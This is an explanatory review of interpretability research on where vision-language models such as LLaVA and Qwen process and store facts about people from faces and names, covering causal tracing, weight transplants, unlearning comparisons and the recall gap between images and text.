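In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied people rather than objects, but looked at whole layers rather than single units. They used a version of LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on MLLMU-Bench, a set of portraits and biographies of invented people. To find where the model uses a person's identity, they applied causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model on the same question. The table gives a made-up example in which Anna lives in Munich and the question is "Where does this person live?"

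| Run | Photograph | Change inside the model | Log-probability of "Munich" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Anna | None | −1 |
| Corrupted | Ben | None | −7 |
| Restored | Ben | One layer's MLP outputs at the image tokens come from the clean run | −5 |

The indirect effect of that layer's MLP is the restored score minus the corrupted one, −5 − (−7) = 2. Restoring the MLP's outputs makes "Munich" about seven times as likely, though its probability is still below 1%. If those outputs had contained nothing specific to Anna, restoring them would have made little difference. The researchers repeated this for every layer and for different groups of tokens, testing the MLP and attention parts separately. To trace names, they put the person's name in the question and swapped it for another name in the corrupted run.

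The MLPs had their largest effects in layers 0 to 5 at the name tokens for names, and in layers 7 to 12 at the image tokens for faces. Attention mattered most at the final token in the middle and later layers. Ko and colleagues conclude that the MLPs retrieve information about the person and attention then gathers it for the answer. They suggest that a name can take effect early because its spelling identifies the person, whereas the model first has to assemble a face from many image tokens.

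The boundaries of these layer ranges are not sharp. When the researchers ranked LLaVA's layers by the effect of the face, leaving out layers 0 and 1, the top eight were 7 to 10, 13 to 15, and 18. The top seven in Qwen2.5-VL were 7 to 13, and the top nine in Qwen3-VL ranged from 8 to 22. As Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIM*, Qwen3-VL also passes information from the middle of its image encoder directly into later decoder layers. This may spread the effect of a face over more layers.

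If faces and names take effect in separate layers, a single MLP unit is unlikely to be where the model first identifies a person from both. A shared unit could still exist later in the network, where information from either source reaches the final token. But tracing can't identify such a unit, because each restoration replaces the output of a whole MLP (11,008 units per layer in LLaVA) at all image tokens at once. The layers also vary little between groups of people. When Ko and colleagues traced five groups in Qwen2.5-VL, the top seven layers were identical in four groups and differed by one layer in the fifth. The ranges therefore show where the model processes people in general, and its processing of any one person could depend on a few units there or on thousands.

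The face trace might also reflect clothes and background, since these change too when Anna's portrait is swapped for Ben's. The model may have learned to associate her biography with one particular picture. Lee and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on MLLMU-Bench did substantially worse on altered views of the same people. They attribute this to the poor quality of the altered pictures, in which even humans often struggle to recognise the person. Tracing with several genuine photographs of each person would be a better test.

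Qwen2.5-VL is built on a Qwen2.5 language model, so it may have inherited the entity cell in layer 2 that affects what Qwen2.5-7B recalls about Barack Obama. Researchers could check that this unit still responds to his typed name, then show the model his photograph. If faces affect the model's processing only from about layer 7, the unit should hardly respond to the photograph, even when the model names him correctly.

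### Which weights store the facts

A layer can have a large effect in causal tracing without storing anything about the person. Suppose layer 6 identifies the face as Anna's and layer 9 only converts this information into a form that later layers can use. Restoring layer 9's output would bring back the answer "Munich", although that layer's weights contain nothing specific to Anna. Tracing therefore shows where the model uses information, but finding where the model stores it requires a different test.

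Ko and colleagues tested where the facts are stored by copying weights from the fine-tuned LLaVA into the original, which had never encountered the invented people. They copied either the MLP or the attention weights, starting at layer 0 and adding one layer at a time, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answers increased. If layer 9 only converts information in a general way, copying its weights should help little, because the original model has no information about Anna for it to convert.

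Copying only the MLP weights produced 79% of the gain from copying both types, and copying only the attention weights produced 58%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the two types partly substitute for each other. For example, if copying both raises the score by 10 points, copying the MLP weights alone raises it by 7.9, and then adding the attention weights raises it by another 2.1. In the opposite order, the attention weights add 5.8 points and the MLP weights add 4.2. The MLP weights are therefore more important, but the attention weights also contain much of what the model learned.

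The gain per layer was largest in layers 8 to 15, which overlaps with the range for faces. However, some of the gain may not come from facts about people. Fine-tuning also teaches a model how to word its answers, and a transplant that passed on only the wording could also make the right answers more likely. A useful control would be to measure how much the transplant raises the log-probability of wrong answers in the same wording, such as "Zurich" for Anna.

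### Removing a person from the model

If certain layers store information about people, changing only those layers should make it possible to remove what the model knows about one person without affecting the rest. Researchers call this unlearning and study it mainly for privacy, but it also tests whether the information is stored in those layers. Ko and colleagues took the MLP layers with the largest effects in the face trace and trained them to make correct answers about 25 people less likely. To protect the model's vision, they also trained it to keep its old answers to questions such as what colour the person's hair is.

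They compared this with MANU, an earlier method that prunes individual units. MANU scores units using data on both the people to forget and the people to keep, whereas the layer-editing method uses only data on the people to forget. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about portraits from each group.

| Model | Method | People to forget | People to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
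| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 72.0 | 71.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Pruning units (MANU) | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Editing selected layers | 46.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Pruning units (MANU) | 46.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Editing selected layers | 36.0 | 74.9 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, pruning lowered scores by 38 points for both the people to forget and the people to keep, so it wasn't selective. Layer editing lowered scores by 48 points for the people to forget and 8.5 for the people to keep. On LLaVA, the two methods were about equally good. The scores for the people to forget are all multiples of 2, which suggests that there were only 50 questions, so the difference between 50.0 and 46.0 is probably two answers. On fill-in-the-blank questions, pruning LLaVA lowered scores for the people to forget slightly more than editing did, and both methods lowered scores for the people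 to keep equally.

The failure on Qwen2.5-VL is what we would expect if each unit helps to represent many people. But the pruning method might have picked the wrong units, and its results vary between studies. When Lee and colleagues pruned Qwen3-VL, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 68.0% to 49.6% for the people the model was meant to forget and only from 69.0% to 61.9% for the others. After they pruned LLaVA, accuracy for the people it was meant to forget didn't fall.

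Changing different parts of the same model is a better test of localisation. Ko and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL, without the extra training that protects vision.

| What the researchers changed | People to forget | People to keep |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs with the largest effects in tracing | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| MLPs with middling effects | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLPs with the smallest effects | 16.0 | 17.2 |
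| MLPs in random layers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention where it had its largest effects | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Only changes to the top MLP layers removed much of the information about the targeted people while leaving information about the others mostly intact. Tracing found a clear peak for attention, but changing attention there removed little, which fits the idea that it mainly moves information at that point. The collapse after changes to random layers is harder to interpret, because the same training may have been too strong for those layers, and a gentler version might have removed people more selectively. Ko and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing results do not necessarily predict which layer is best to edit.

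Editing selected layers had less of an advantage when the researchers tried to remove information about 50 people instead of 25. In Qwen2.5-VL, it reduced correct answers about those 50 people only from 89% to 73%. Pruning reduced them to 56%, but correct answers about the people whose information was meant to stay also fell, from 82.9% to 50.6%.

### Cutting the route from the face

A model that has been edited so that it no longer answers questions about Anna's portrait may still have the facts about her. The edit could have erased facts such as where she lives, or it could have stopped her face from leading to them. The simplest way to tell which happened is to remove her by editing only the layers that process faces, and then ask about her by name.

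Ko and colleagues came close to this test. In LLaVA, they first changed the layers for names and then those for faces. Correct answers about portraits fell from 72% to 38% for the people to forget, and from 69% to 59% for the people to keep. When questions used the names of the people to keep, correct answers barely changed, from 36% to 34%. Updating the whole decoder in both steps instead halved that score to 18%, and the model forgot much less about the people to forget. This supports the idea that the two routes use separate layers. But the researchers had already made the model forget the target people's names, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model keeps facts about a person when it can no longer reach them from the face.

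Lee and colleagues changed only the image encoder. Questions without a picture don't use the encoder, so the model answers them exactly as before. On ReMem, another benchmark of invented people, LLaVA's accuracy on the people it was meant to forget fell from 93.3% to 30.0%, and its accuracy on the others fell from 100% to 76.7%. In Ko and colleagues' test on ReMem, changing the decoder's MLPs reduced accuracy on the people to forget by a similar amount, from 93% to 37%, and accuracy on the others was less affected.

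Both edits work, so removing facts by editing one part of the model is weak evidence that the facts were stored there. An edit to the image encoder can hide a person's facts even if they are all in the decoder. The two studies come from the same five researchers but point to different parts of the model as a good place to intervene. *Where Identity Lives* recommends the decoder's MLPs, partly because they had the lowest Fisher overlap, a measure of how much the same weights matter for identity and for visible details. For each weight, the researchers calculated how sensitive the answers were to a small change, once for each type of question, and then took the cosine between the two lists. If the sensitivities of three weights are (4, 1, 0) for identity and (0, 1, 4) for visible details, the cosine is 1/17 ≈ 0.06, so mostly different weights matter for the two tasks. Overlap was highest in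 the image encoder and projector. Yet Lee and colleagues edited the image encoder with little harm to perception, because they limited how much they changed the weights that mattered for other people. After the edit, 82.7% of the model's answers about visible details still had the same meaning.

When asked about the job of a man called Kenji Tanaka, their edited model replied that Akira Kimura was a cafe server. It had apparently mistaken the face for someone else's but could still connect people with jobs. If the job really was Kimura's, this would suggest that the model first identifies the person and then retrieves facts about them. One example can't establish this, particularly since the training answers often included the person's name.

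### How much comes from fine-tuning

The models learned about all of these people through fine-tuning, so the results may reflect how models learn a small set of biographies more than how they store celebrities from their original training. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that the layers may look more sharply separated than they would for people who appear in many varied web pages and pictures. They also ran each experiment only once, with one random seed, on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

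To examine what fine-tuning adds, Lee and colleagues recorded the vector in the last decoder layer just before the model answered questions about identity or visible details. In the fine-tuned models, vectors for identity questions clustered by person, so "What is this person's name?" and "Where does this person work?" gave similar vectors for the same portrait. Vectors for questions about visible details clustered by the type of question instead.

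The clustering score is 1 if automatic clusters match the people perfectly and about 0 if the match is no better than chance. In LLaVA, it was −0.02 in layer 12 and 0.82 in the last layer. In Qwen3-VL, it was 0.23 in layer 12 and 0.97 in the last layer. So if a unit in the middle of the network represented a person in the same way for every question, it would have to be a small part of what the layer contains.

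The original LLaVA had almost no clusters by person, and the fine-tuned model did not form strong ones for portraits it hadn't seen in training. Even for familiar portraits, the clusters did not extend to identity questions in a new form. A concept of Anna should be available for any question about her, so the clusters seem closer to a set of learned answers than to a concept of her. The two kinds of question were already somewhat distinct before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning increased the distance between their average vectors only a little, from 40.7 to 46.4, but it made the difference between them the main way the vectors varied.

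An intervention on the portraits did carry over to other questions. Lee and colleagues learned a pattern of pixels that, when added to a portrait, made the model refuse to answer four identity questions. The pattern also made LLaVA refuse all 11 other identity questions and Qwen3-VL refuse 85% of them, but the models refused at most 10% of questions about visible details. Identifying a person and describing visible details are therefore partly separable abilities, though they still overlap, since only 63.3% of LLaVA's answers about visible details kept their meaning with the pattern added.

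### Why a face brings back fewer facts than a name

Models usually recall less about something from a picture than from its name. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) found that average accuracy was 42.05% with pictures, less than half the accuracy with text. For handwritten digits, it was 31.28%, compared with 98.66% when the model received the digit as text. Digits are easy to recognise, so recognition failures are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

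*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) tests recognition separately from recall. The researchers first asked the model to name the subject of each picture. For the subjects it named correctly, they compared its answers to factual questions when it was given the picture and when it was given the name. The model was still less accurate with the picture. They hypothesize that it identifies the subject too late, so that once the information has moved from the image tokens to later positions, too few layers remain to retrieve the fact, and the model sometimes just gives the subject's name.

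The tracing results partly fit this hypothesis, because a face took effect several layers later than a name. But LLaVA still has about 20 layers after layer 12, so the number of remaining layers is probably not the obstacle. Instead, the early layers may be where the model retrieves facts learned from text, and information from a face may arrive only after those layers have run.

In that case, the gap should depend on how the model learned the facts. Before any unlearning, the fine-tuned LLaVA in Ko and colleagues' two-step experiment correctly answered 69% of the portrait questions about the invented people whose facts it was meant to keep, but only 36% of the questions that used their names. This is the reverse of the usual gap. The two sets of questions may not have been equally hard, but the result suggests that a model can recall facts from a face quite well if training has connected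 the two directly. For most celebrities, a model has probably read far more facts next to the name than next to a photograph.

Larger models don't necessarily close the gap. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested cultural concepts instead of people. Scores for describing a concept from its name were about 29 points higher in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 than in the 4-billion version, but scores for recognising it in a picture were only 11 points higher. Between the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, description improved by 21 points and recognition by fewer than 2. These results concern recognition, not recall after recognition, so they reveal an additional bottleneck but don't test the hypothesis about timing.

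Researchers could test that hypothesis by taking the image tokens' vectors after layer 12, when the face has taken effect, and inserting them at layer 0 in a second run. The information about the face would then pass through the early layers that normally process a name. If the model recalled more facts about people it had already named correctly, late identification would explain at least part of the gap. If not, the early layers may retrieve facts only from something that resembles a written name.
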